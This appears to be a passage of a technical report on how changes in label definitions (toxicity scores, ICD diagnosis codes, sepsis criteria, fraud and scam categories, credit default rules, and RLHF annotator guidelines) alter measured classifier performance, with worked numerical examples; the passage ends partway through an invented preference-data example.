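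Users then chose their own thresholds, often without reporting them. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set in which half the comments were toxic, which is far from the mix on most websites. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that balanced set. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds fall from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7/0.3) × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12, which is a probability of 11%. Two studies using the same threshold could therefore flag comments with very different chances of being toxic.

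Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure other concepts, such as hate speech or political incivility. On tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score against human judgments of incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. The low F1 score reflects the difference between the definitions of toxicity and incivility, as well as any weakness in the model.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective gave researchers a shared standard that made studies easier to compare, that updates were necessary as slurs and coded language evolved, and that Perspective beat academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, although it did poorly in absolute terms. They also point out that its flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than its competitors did about their own tools. The objection that seems hardest to answer is that Jigsaw could have let users request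 a dated version of the model, so that updates would not have affected older comparisons.

Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old texts. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which they recommend only as a fixed reference for historical comparisons. They found no existing classifier that offers both citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures. OpenAI's moderation service has an alias for the latest model, so the model behind that name may change. For classifiers that read a policy as part of their input, whoever writes the prompt decides what they measure. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Researchers who switch to it can keep the model unchanged, but its scores will still reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

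## Medicine: new diagnosis codes and new disease definitions

Hospitals and insurers record each diagnosis as a code, and developers of medical classifiers often use these codes as labels or inputs. Health authorities publish their definitions and announce when new ones take effect, so changes are easier to study in medicine than in content moderation.

An authority may issue a new code book for the same diseases, so a patient with diabetes gets a new code but still has diabetes. Experts may also redefine a disease, so a patient who had it under the old definition may not have it under the new one. Only a redefinition is meant to change who counts as a case, but a new code book often does too, because somebody has to decide which new codes belong in each existing category.

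### A code book with five times as many codes

On October 1, 2015, US hospitals and doctors switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. Both are American adaptations of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, count 14,567 usable codes in ICD-9-CM and 71,486 in ICD-10-CM. Only 5% of the old codes correspond to exactly one new code. The switch was abrupt, with 99.8% of the diagnoses from October 2015 already recorded in the new codes.

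Insurers and researchers usually use grouping systems to sort the 70,000 codes into a manageable number of categories. Ellis and colleagues tested three of these systems on private insurance claims from 2010 to 2017, which covered more than 18 million people in every month. For each category, they calculated the share of people with at least one diagnosis in that category in a month. They then fitted separate trend lines before and after the switch, adjusting for seasonal variation, and measured the gap between the lines in October 2015.

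| Grouping system | Typical use | Categories | Rose or fell at once by 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters | disease statistics | 19 | 0 |
| HHS-HCC, from the US health department | moving money between health plans with sicker and healthier members | 127 | 20 (15.7%) |
| AHRQ-CCS, from a federal research agency | research, payment and quality measurement | 282 | 46 (16.3%) |

The WHO chapters are broad (one covers all diseases of the circulatory system), so a case recoded from one heart condition to another stays in the same chapter. People use narrower categories for payment and prediction, and a recoded case is more likely to move between those.

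Under the old code book, for example, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate diagnoses, and the HHS system would not necessarily count the patient as having a complication. The new book has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which the HHS system puts in a complication category. Largely because of new codes like this one, the prevalence of diabetes with chronic complications immediately rose by 92%, while that of diabetes without complications fell by 19%. These changes amount to about 25 more people per 10,000 in the first category and 22 fewer in the second.

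The HHS category for heart attacks grew even more, by 132%, after HHS started to include a common type known as non-STEMI. The AHRQ category, which already included non-STEMI, showed no meaningful change. Since both systems went through the same change of code book, the jump must come mainly from HHS's decision to include non-STEMI. If no cases left the HHS category, a classifier that recognized the old category perfectly would have a recall of 1/2.32, or about 43%, on the new one.

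Some changes took longer to appear. Many of the new codes for preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, became available in 2015, but doctors rarely used them before 2017. By December 2017, 30 of the 127 HHS categories and 61 of the 282 AHRQ categories were at least 20% above or below the levels projected from their old trends. A developer therefore can't always tell from a guideline's effective date when the labels changed.

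### Stable totals can hide changes

Yoon and Chow (2017), in *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016*, followed 1.0 million Veterans Affairs patients through the last two years of ICD-9 and the first year of ICD-10. Most of the 34 chronic conditions studied had similar rates throughout. Among the exceptions, arthritis fell from 20.0% to 14.8% of patients and tobacco dependence from 15.9% to 12.4%. Yoon and Chow could not tell whether doctors had become less likely to record these conditions or the new codes were more accurate.

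The rate of a diagnosis can stay steady while the patients who have it change. The share of patients with peripheral vascular disease, a narrowing of blood vessels outside the heart and brain, rose only from 5.2% to 5.4% in the first year of the new codes. But 2.4% of all patients lost the diagnosis that year, compared with 1.6% the year before, and 2.6% gained it, compared with 2.1%. Some turnover is normal, because patients don't see a doctor about every condition every year, but the increase in both directions suggests that the new codes also moved people in and out of the category.

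*Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US* (Hirai, Owens and colleagues, 2022), a study of 6 million hospital deliveries, also found offsetting changes. The overall rate of severe maternal morbidity, a combined measure of 20 life-threatening complications of childbirth, was about 70 per 10,000 deliveries and showed no significant jump at the switch. However, the rate of a severe clotting disorder fell by 7.9 per 10,000, and the rate of eclampsia, which causes seizures, rose by 4.3. Eclampsia was back at its 2012 rate by 2019, so the rise may have come from doctors and coders learning the new system.

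Hirai and colleagues also checked deaths in hospital, which don't depend on diagnosis codes, and found no significant jump. This makes it less likely that childbirth suddenly became more or less dangerous in October 2015. An earlier study had reported a significant drop in the combined measure at the switch. When Hirai and colleagues analyzed the same years with a revised list of codes, the estimated change was zero. The apparent improvement in mothers' health seems to have depended on which codes the researchers included.

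### Coding the same deaths twice

A jump in a time series is indirect evidence, because something else might have happened in the same month. Mortality statisticians have a more direct method, called dual coding or bridge coding. They classify the same set of death certificates under both the old and the new rules, so any difference must come from the rules or from errors in applying them.

The United States adopted ICD-10 for causes of death in 1999, 16 years before doctors started to use its clinical version. To prepare for the break in the statistics, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, went back to deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and coded them again under ICD-10. For each cause *i*, they calculated a comparability ratio:

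*C*ᵢ = (deaths assigned to cause *i* under ICD-10) / (deaths assigned to cause *i* under ICD-9).

The old rules attributed 17,791 deaths to septicemia (blood poisoning) and the new ones 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. For viral hepatitis, the count fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.83. These preliminary figures cover 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total. The sample was not random because it left out most of the certificates that the coding software could not process. The final version has both sets of codes for all but 0.9% of 2,318,212 deaths, according to Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*.

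In CDC's *Comparability ratio*, the final ratios for selected causes range from 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease. The low figure for pneumonia comes more from a definition change, a new rule introduced with the ICD-10 codes, than from the codes themselves. A death certificate often lists several conditions, but the statistics count only the one that started the chain of events leading to death. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a patient has a stroke and then dies of pneumonia, the death is more likely to be attributed to the stroke under the new rules.

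To compare 1998 with 1999, statisticians multiply the 1998 figure by the ratio. Wisconsin DHS's *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives the example of septicemia, which caused 376 deaths in the state in 1999. The adjusted figure for 1998 is 379, so the original count was about 318. Without the adjustment, septicemia deaths would seem to have risen by 18%, when they hardly changed.

Like prevalence, the ratio reflects only the net change, and Anderson and colleagues warn that a ratio of 1.00 can hide gains and losses that cancel out. A ratio close to 1 can also involve many people when the category is large. Heart disease had a preliminary ratio of 0.986, which meant a net loss of 8,841 deaths from the category. CDC adds that the national ratios may not be suitable for particular ages, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between groups.

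The double-coded records are more useful than the ratio for maintaining a classifier because they give both labels for each death. Maintainers can list the deaths that changed category and count gains and losses separately. The ratio alone can correct only totals, not individual labels.

### Two classifiers and the 2015 switch

When codes are inputs to a model, a new code book can reduce accuracy even if the label's meaning stays the same. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used records of 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from the MIMIC-IV database. They trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital, using personal details and diagnosis and procedure codes. They then tested each model on every year.

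The models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch, even though the researchers had first merged the old and new codes into common chapters. The switch changed how doctors described patients, and therefore what a given chapter indicated about a patient's chances of survival. The rule for the label stayed the same, because a patient who died in 2010 still counts as a death, so the break appeared only in the input data.

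The break appears around 2014 in their results, a year before the real switch. MIMIC-IV disguises admission dates to protect patients, so the year the researchers assigned to each admission could be off by up to a year either way. They acknowledge that their method of assigning years may have made the break look sharper than it was. Their main conclusions held when they used the database's original three-year periods instead.

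A second classifier was almost unaffected. In *Development of Phenotyping Algorithms for the Identification of Organ Transplant Recipients*, Wheless, Baker and colleagues (2020) set out to identify transplant recipients in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A transplant code alone isn't enough to identify a recipient, since doctors also use such codes for people they are only evaluating. The researchers read the charts of 1,350 patients with at least one transplant code, found 827 recipients, and trained several models to recognize them from their codes. One model had an F-score (the same measure as F1) of 0.92 before the switch and 0.89 after it.

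There are several likely reasons for this stability:

- The labels came from people reading charts, so the new code book could not change them.
- The model received codes from both books as inputs and learned from patients in both periods, so it was not a frozen model facing codes it had never seen.
- It also used billing codes for surgical procedures from a separate system, which the switch left alone.
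- Whether someone has received a new kidney is a much clearer question than whether a case of diabetes has complications.

The test is also weaker than it looks because Wheless and colleagues date the switch to October 1, 2014, a year too early. Their "after" period therefore includes a year in which hospitals still used the old codes. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes the law that postponed the switch from 2014 to 2015, which may explain the mistake.

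### Three definitions of sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection. Hospitals want to detect it early because delays in treatment increase the risk of death. But electronic patient records have no field that reliably shows whether a patient had sepsis, so researchers have to infer it from test results, vital signs and treatments. US institutions have adopted different rules for doing this.

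| Definition | Main use | What it looks for, in simplified form |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research and model development | signs that doctors suspect an infection, such as a blood culture and antibiotics, and a worsening of at least two points on a scale of organ failure |
| SEP-1 | quality reports that hospitals must make to Medicare, the federal insurance program | at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, and organ dysfunction |
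| Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) | national disease surveillance by the CDC | a blood culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction |

These definitions serve different purposes, so none is simply a mistaken version of another. Sepsis-3 was designed to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly, and it accepts a loose test for infection. The CDC wanted a count comparable between hospitals and over time, so it required several days of antibiotics to exclude patients whose doctors had suspected an infection and then ruled it out.

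Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model under all three definitions. The model is the second version of a product from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, and may be the most widely used type of machine-learning model in health care. The researchers trained it on about 250,000 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, with Sepsis-3 as the label. From March to August 2024, with its weights fixed, it scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Doctors didn't see the scores, so the model could not influence treatment.

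The test covered 198,494 encounters, including emergency department visits. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as well as AUROC. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A model that scores patients at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the condition.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
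| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AUPRC divided by the share with sepsis | 8.2 | 13.4 | 5.6 |

Dutta and colleagues say the model performs best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. That is true by AUPRC, but by AUROC the model does best on SEP-1. Much of this difference comes from how common sepsis is under each definition. Precision tends to be lower when there are fewer cases to find, and SEP-1 has fewer than half as many as Sepsis-3. Dividing AUPRC by the share of encounters with sepsis roughly corrects for this, and SEP-1 then ranks first again.

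### Why the model ranks better under another definition

It may seem odd that a model ranks patients best under a definition it never learned. This can happen when the other definition leaves out the cases that are hard to recognize. Suppose the training definition covers 100 severe and 200 mild cases among 200,000 patients. A severe case gets a higher score than a random patient without sepsis 97% of the time, and a mild case does so 85% of the time. AUROC is then

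(100 × 0.97 + 200 × 0.85) / 300 = 0.89.

If a narrower definition counts only the severe cases, AUROC rises to about 0.97. The 200 mild cases are now grouped with the patients without sepsis, but they are too few among 200,000 to affect AUROC much. They affect precision far more, because each mild case that the model flags is now a false alarm.

The study has some evidence that severity plays this role. Of the patients with sepsis under SEP-1, 21.9% died in the hospital, compared with 18.7% under ASE. SEP-1 also requires signs of inflammation, which typically show up in vital signs and blood tests, and the model uses both as inputs. Among patients whom emergency staff rated most urgent, nearly all of whom are very ill, SEP-1's advantage over Sepsis-3 disappeared (0.73 versus 0.74), though that group had only 78 SEP-1 cases. The advantage was larger among patients admitted from the emergency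 department (0.84 versus 0.75), so it doesn't come only from the many people with minor problems whom the hospitals sent home.

Severity can't be the whole explanation, since ASE patients also died often and the model performed worst on them. Timing probably matters too. A prediction is useful only before sepsis begins, so the analysis used each patient's highest score before onset. Median onset was 5.8 hours after arrival under SEP-1, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours under ASE. When onset is later, the model has more measurements to use and the patient has had more time to become visibly ill. The three definitions fall in the same order by AUROC, which fits this explanation, but Dutta and colleagues did not test it, and with only three definitions the match could easily be a coincidence.

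A high AUROC under a new definition is therefore a poor reason to leave a system unchanged. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of all encounters, or about 42,000. Under Sepsis-3, its precision was 11.4% and its recall 82.4%, so staff would have to check about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If a hospital kept that threshold but switched to SEP-1, precision could not exceed about 6%, because there are only 2,366 SEP-1 cases. The model would then produce about twice as many false alarms per true one as under Sepsis-3, even though its AUROC is highest under SEP-1.

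Published scores are also hard to compare when studies define sepsis differently. The first version of Epic's model had fixed weights, so every hospital ran the same one. Dutta and colleagues cite AUROCs for it of 0.63 under a definition based on SEP-1, 0.77 under Sepsis-3 and 0.83 under a definition based on diagnosis codes. These figures come from different hospitals with different patients, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the definitions. Dutta and colleagues' own comparison avoids this problem by applying all three definitions to the same encounters.

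The ASE definition, which is the basis for a proposed national measure of hospital deaths, may soon be revised. An updated version was under consideration when Dutta and colleagues wrote their paper.

### When sepsis begins

Two research groups can both use the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and still give their models different labels, because Sepsis-3 doesn't specify when sepsis starts. Researchers have used at least three start times: when organ function gets worse, when doctors first suspect an infection, or whichever comes first.

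The choice matters for a model that has to predict sepsis in advance. Suppose doctors take a blood culture and start antibiotics at 2 p.m., and the patient's organ function gets worse at 8 p.m. At 10 a.m., the model has to predict whether sepsis will begin within six hours. The correct answer is yes if suspicion of infection marks the start and no if the decline in organ function does.

In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) trained three types of model for each of the three readings, using intensive-care records from an older version of the Boston database. The figures are AUROCs for predicting sepsis six hours ahead.

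| Model | Organ function gets worse | Doctors suspect infection | Whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Neural network | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.793 |
| Survival model | 0.799 | 0.844 | 0.780 |

The boosted trees performed best under every reading of the definition. But comparing the trees under the third reading (0.829) with the survival model under the second (0.844) would make the survival model look better. Cohen and colleagues found that the reading changed AUROC by up to 6 points, while the type of model changed it by 1 to 5.

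The researchers retrained the models for each reading, so the figures show how hard each version of the task is. Much of the difference also comes from which patients were excluded. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, and a reading that dates sepsis earlier excludes more patients. When they excluded the same patients under all three readings, the gap between the second and third readings shrank from 6.3 points to 1.2 for the neural network and from 6.4 to 1.5 for the survival model, but only from 4.0 to 2.2 for the boosted trees. For the first two models, the reading mattered mainly because it determined which patients were in the data.

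## Fraud detection: what is counted as fraud

Dutta and colleagues could apply three definitions of sepsis to the same patients because hospital records contained the necessary measurements. Payment records rarely allow this, because they include the amount, time, device and recipient, but not whether the account holder made the payment or whether they were deceived into making it. A bank usually has to learn that from the customer, often weeks later, and the label it then records depends on which losses it counts as fraud.

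### From a disputed payment to a label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number in an online shop. The cardholder notices the charge on the next statement and disputes it with the bank that issued the card. The bank files a chargeback, a demand to reverse the payment, and the chargeback record becomes a "fraud" label in the training data. Payments without a chargeback count as legitimate by default.

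*Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026) describes three ways an attempted fraud can go unlabeled. The system may decline the purchase, the victim may not report it, or the chargeback, which typically takes 30 to 120 days, may arrive too late for the next round of training. In one example, the system approves 65% of purchases with stolen cards, victims report 80% of those, and 85% of the resulting chargebacks arrive in time, so 100 attempts produce about 44 labels. These rates are illustrative, as the paper is purely theoretical.

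Dhama argues that "fraud" covers five kinds of conduct, which produce labels in different ways.

| Conduct | Who produces the label | Main problem with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses someone else's card or account | the victim | some victims never report, and labels arrive late |
| A cardholder disputes a purchase they really made | the cardholder | the claim is a lie |
| A criminal builds up credit under an invented identity, spends it all and disappears | the lender, when it writes off the debt | there are no labels during the build-up |
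| A merchant disguises illegal sales as ordinary ones | the merchant's bank, through monitoring | there are few labels, because buyers don't complain |
| A scammer persuades a customer to send money | the victim | many victims don't report, and banks may record the loss as "not fraud" |

Scams and cases where account holders dispute their own purchases are especially hard to classify because the account holder made the payment in both. If "fraud" means an unauthorized payment, neither is fraud.

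### Purchases that customers dispute themselves

In another of Dhama's examples, a cardholder buys a $500 device, keeps it, and tells the bank that someone else bought it. If the claim has an 85% chance of success and a 5% chance of a $2,000 penalty, its expected value is 0.85 × $500 − 0.05 × $2,000 = $325. Training on the resulting chargeback teaches a model to classify an ordinary purchase from the customer's usual device as fraud.

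Whether that label is wrong depends on the definition of fraud, and Dhama's paper uses two. Its formal setup counts self-disputed purchases as a type of fraud, so the correct label is 1, but its example calls the purchase legitimate and gives the correct label as 0. Both make sense because the purchase was genuine and the later claim was fraudulent. A model that approves purchases should normally treat this one as legitimate, while a model that screens claims should flag the claim. Training both on a single "fraud" column would give at least one of them the wrong labels.

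Card networks attach reason codes to chargebacks, and Dhama suggests using them to separate thieves from dishonest customers once a dispute is fully resolved. Mastercard's code 4837 means "no cardholder authorization", and 4853 means "cardholder dispute". But the customer in the example denies authorizing the purchase, which fits 4837, and a customer whose parcel never arrived could honestly file a dispute under 4853. Dhama acknowledges that the most frequent classification error is confusing theft with self-disputed purchases. Evidence from the merchant can help, since a bank may reverse a chargeback after seeing proof of delivery.

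Johannes Kolbeinsson, who runs the payments company Paystrax, argues in Electronic Payments International that the networks' rules cause false labels. Kolbeinsson describes a customer who forgot to cancel a subscription and had confirmed the payment through 3D Secure, an online identity check. Kolbeinsson says this customer can start a chargeback only by calling the payment fraud, and that the merchant can't contest the claim. This is hard to reconcile with Dhama's account, in which the networks have a code for other disputes and merchants can submit evidence. Companies like Paystrax face penalties when their merchants have too many fraud chargebacks, so Kolbeinsson has an interest in a narrower definition of fraud.

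Kolbeinsson says the card networks estimate that such "friendly fraud" makes up 50–75% of fraud chargebacks in some sectors, but doesn't name the sectors. If that is correct, at least half of the "fraud" labels in those sectors are attached to genuine purchases. But the complaint is about how the rules work now, and is not evidence that the networks changed their definition on a particular date.

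### The Federal Reserve's classification schemes

American banks have often classified the same kind of incident differently. The Federal Reserve led an industry group on this problem in 2019 and 2020, and the group produced the FraudClassifier model. The model is a set of questions for people to answer, not a trained classifier. The Federal Reserve's *FAQs for the FraudClassifier Model* lists three questions: who initiated the payment, how the fraud was carried out, and which tactics the perpetrator used.

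The scheme covers fraud that involves authorized payments, which the Federal Reserve describes as "often overlooked and underreported". The Federal Reserve's *Better Fraud Data. Better Defense* gives the example of Joan, who wires $10,000 to a man she met on a dating site and never hears from him again. This is fraud because an "authorized party was manipulated". Betsy orders goods, receives them and then denies having ordered them, which is also fraud because she has made a "false claim". A bank that had counted only unauthorized payments would have to start labeling both cases as fraud if it adopted the scheme.

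In 2024, the Federal Reserve introduced the ScamClassifier model, which defines a scam as deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain. The model then separates scams that led to authorized payments from those that led to unauthorized ones. If someone reads out a one-time passcode to a fake bank employee, who then empties the account, that person is the victim of a scam, but the payment is unauthorized. A bank that counts unauthorized payments as fraud should already count this case, so adding "scams" to the category changes only the labels of scams with authorized payments.

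Both schemes are voluntary and create no legal definitions or reporting duties. Payments NZ, which governs New Zealand's three core payment clearing systems, has adopted the FraudClassifier for its member organizations. According to the Federal Reserve, organizations use it for internal reporting, prevention strategies and coordination. A bank can do all of this and still train its model on chargebacks. Its reports and its model would then be based on different definitions of fraud.

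### Authorized payment scams in the UK

British regulators call a payment like Joan's an authorised push payment (APP) scam. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) defines this as a case where someone dishonestly persuades a consumer to transfer money to an account the consumer doesn't control, and the recipient or the purpose is not what the consumer intended. Since October 7, 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half.

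Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, reports that under the earlier system many large banks had followed a voluntary reimbursement code since 2019, and that by 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions. These banks therefore already had reason to record scams that targeted their own customers. The change was probably larger for receiving banks, which generally had not been liable when a scammer's account received the money.

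The new rules changed who pays for a scam, which is a separate question from what counts as fraud. They exclude payments to crypto exchanges, international payments and most transfers between a person's own accounts. A customer tricked into sending money to a crypto exchange has still been deceived, but has no right to reimbursement under these rules. Firms can also reject a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, even though the scammer may have used the same story on a more careful victim.

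A bank that used "reimbursed" as its fraud label would miss many scams. By March 2026, customers had reported about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 (69%) were in scope for reimbursement, according to PSR (2026). Some of the others may have been ordinary disputes with a seller rather than scams.

The choice of which cases to count also affects published statistics. The PSR reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost over the first 18 months, while Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% for the first year. The periods differ, but most of the gap is more likely due to Frontier Economics including many losses outside the scope of the rules. Its figures for individual firms range from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded their data differently. Most included crypto payments and transfers between a customer's own accounts, but some left them out.

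### A bank adds scams to its fraud category

Suppose a bank has counted only unauthorized payments as fraud and now adds authorized scams, but keeps the model it trained on unauthorized fraud alone. In one month, customers make a million payments, including 600 unauthorized ones and 400 authorized scams. These numbers are invented, but the 40% share for scams is plausible, since scams over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, made up about 35% of the £1.3 billion in fraud losses reported in 2025.

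| | Total | Flagged by the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized payments | 600 | 480 |
| Authorized scams | 400 | 20 |
| Legitimate payments | 999,000 | 1,000 |

Under the old definition, recall is 480 / 600, or 80%. Under the new one, it is 500 / 1,000, or 50%. More generally, if scams are a share *s* of all fraud under the new definition, and the model catches a share *r*ᵤ of unauthorized payments and *r*ₛ of scams, then

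recall = (1 − *s*) *r*ᵤ + *s* *r*ₛ.

Precision rises from 480 / 1,500 (32%) to 500 / 1,500 (33%) because 20 former false alarms now count as correct. A team that looks only at the payments its model flags would conclude the model had improved.

Retraining on correct labels may not restore recall. Dhama proves that if scam payments have the same distribution of inputs as legitimate payments, no model can rank them better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). This follows directly from the assumption, so its relevance depends on how closely real scams meet it. A victim sends the money from their usual phone, at home and at a normal hour, so the payment looks ordinary. However, the receiving account may have a suspicious history, and the victim may behave unusually while logged in. Dhama treats such signals as outside standard transaction data. A bank that starts counting scams as fraud may therefore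 need new inputs as well as new labels.

### Why late labels hide the drop

The bank can't calculate these recall figures at the end of the month because it doesn't yet know about most of the fraud its model missed. Suppose investigators phone customers about every flagged payment and settle those cases immediately. The bank learns of the other 120 unauthorized payments and 380 scams only when victims report them. Victims report half of the missed unauthorized payments within a month and all of them within four. They report 10% of the missed scams within one month, 50% within four and 100% within 13, the UK's time limit for claims.

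| Time since the payments | Missed unauthorized payments known | Missed scams known | Measured recall, old definition | Measured recall, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 38 | 89% | 84% |
| 4 months | 120 | 190 | 80% | 62% |
| 13 months | 120 | 380 | 80% | 50% |

After a month, measured recall under the new definition is 84%. If the bank compares this with the 80% it knows from older, fully reported months, the model seems to have improved. Comparing recall at the same age, 84% with 89%, is fairer but shows a drop of only 5 points, when the true drop is 30. If half of the missed scams are never reported, measured recall stays at 62% permanently.

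Late reports also affect training. If the bank retrains after a month, its data label as legitimate 342 scams that had not yet been reported. Waiting longer gives the bank better labels but keeps the old model in use.

The UK's scam statistics show how delay can obscure a trend. The banking association UK Finance counts claims by the date firms closed them, and it reported more claims in 2025 than in 2024. Frontier Economics dated scams by when they happened and found that the average monthly value sent over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. Both findings can be true because victims of investment scams can take a long time to realize what has happened, and many claims closed in 2025 probably concerned scams from before the new rules. Dating scams by when they happened also has a weakness, because the newest scams are the least completely reported, so Frontier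 Economics draws no conclusion about long-running scams.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Few published studies measure fraud models before and after a change in labeling guidelines, and banks have a reason not to reveal how much fraud their models miss. Lamaakal's experiments measured losses on payment records, but they used rules that a program could apply rather than reports from victims.

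The UK evaluation found that 20 firms had expanded their own systems for monitoring and profiling payments out of customers' accounts since 2023, and several reported using more machine learning. Many also bought outside data, such as risk information about the receiving account or signs of unusual behavior on a customer's device, which fits Dhama's argument that ordinary payment data are not enough. These counts are rough because Frontier Economics classified the firms' written answers itself, and it calls the result illustrative.

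Scam losses fell most at firms that had the highest rates before the policy. This is reasonable evidence that the reimbursement rules helped, but it doesn't show how the models performed, because firms also added warnings, held suspicious payments and set up teams to talk customers out of sending money. Fraudsters who adapt to such controls cause a separate kind of drift, which can lower recall even if the definition of fraud stays the same.

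A model trained on unauthorized payments very likely loses recall when a bank starts counting scams as fraud, because its training labels didn't teach it to recognize them. This is an inference, and the size of the loss depends on how many scams the old model happened to catch, which can't be determined from the published figures on losses and reimbursement.

### A new definition of credit default

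Bank regulators have dealt with the same problem more explicitly in lending. Regulators let some banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and these estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold. In the EU, a borrower is in default if a material amount is more than 90 days overdue or if the bank considers full repayment unlikely. Banks had applied these criteria in different ways, so the European Banking Authority (EBA) set common rules, which took effect on January 1, 2021.

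The EBA's *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2017) told banks with their own models to do three things:

- adjust their historical data to the new definition where possible;
- assess how the new definition affected their risk estimates and capital requirements;
- add a margin of conservatism for distortions from data that still followed inconsistent definitions.

Each bank's internal validation team had to check the changes, and some changes also needed a supervisor's approval. Banks had to reassess the margin as new data came in, until their data covered a long enough period under a single definition. The margin makes estimates from an archive of mixed definitions more cautious while some labels remain unreliable, but it doesn't correct the labels.

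Adjusting old data is often easier for defaults than for fraud. A bank that has kept its payment histories can recalculate how many days a loan was overdue in 2015, but it can't tell whether a customer was deceived that year unless someone asked and wrote down the answer. The guidelines also required banks to assess the effect of the new definition. Public evidence on fraud models lacks this kind of comparison, although the banks made theirs for their supervisors and not for publication.

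The work of revising models can also be a reason to keep a definition. When a bank gives a struggling borrower easier terms, the loan counts as defaulted if its present value falls by more than 1%. The EBA considered a higher limit, such as 5%, in its *Guidelines on amending Guidelines on the application of the definition of default* (2026). Waiving a year's interest on a 4% loan reduces its value by about 4%, so under a 5% limit such a loan would no longer have counted as defaulted. The EBA kept the 1% limit mainly because it regards loans with these losses as genuine defaults, but it also noted that any change in the definition would require banks to develop and validate new models.

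It did change a rule for factoring, in which a bank buys a company's unpaid invoices and collects the money from the company's customers. A customer who pays every invoice 45 days late may always owe something overdue, even though no invoice is ever 90 days late. The old rules exempted such customers only if no invoice was more than 30 days overdue, so this one could count as being in default. The new rules raise that limit to 90 days. The same payment history will no longer count as a default, and banks will have to remove such cases from the default data they use to estimate risk.

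## Preference data and reward models

A stored preference typically consists of a prompt, two answers and a mark for the one an annotator judged better. If the annotator chose the more cautious answer two years ago, chatbot developers can't tell from this record whether the annotator was following a guideline that favored caution or had noticed a mistake in the other answer. This makes old labels harder to update when developers revise their instructions to annotators. Banks, by contrast, can often apply a new definition of default to old loans, because their records show how late each payment was.

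Developers train a reward model on this preference data and then use its scores to train the chatbot, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A revised guideline therefore affects the chatbot only if annotators start preferring different answers, the reward model learns the new preferences, and the chatbot changes in response to the new rewards. Most available evidence covers only one or two of these steps.

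### How comparisons become rewards

Most reward models build on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, or reward, and assumes that people's choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If answers A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Solving for the difference gives

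*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

The reward gap between two answers is the log-odds that annotators prefer the first. A gap of 0 means they are evenly split, a gap of 1 means 73% prefer the first, and a gap of 2 means 88% do. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the gap unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

As with the harassment classifier, training pushes the model's prediction toward the share *p* of labels that favor A, so the fitted reward gap is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). That share depends on the guideline, which an ordinary reward model doesn't receive as an input. If annotators used one guideline for some labels and another for the rest, the model fits the difference as if it were ordinary disagreement between people.

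### A dataset with two guidelines

Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day. One answer tells the user to ask a pharmacist, and the other gives the limit on the package and warns about stomach problems. In this invented example, 80% of annotators prefer the first answer under the old guideline, which favors caution, but only 30% do under the new one, which penalizes needless refusals. Half of the labels in the dataset come from each period.

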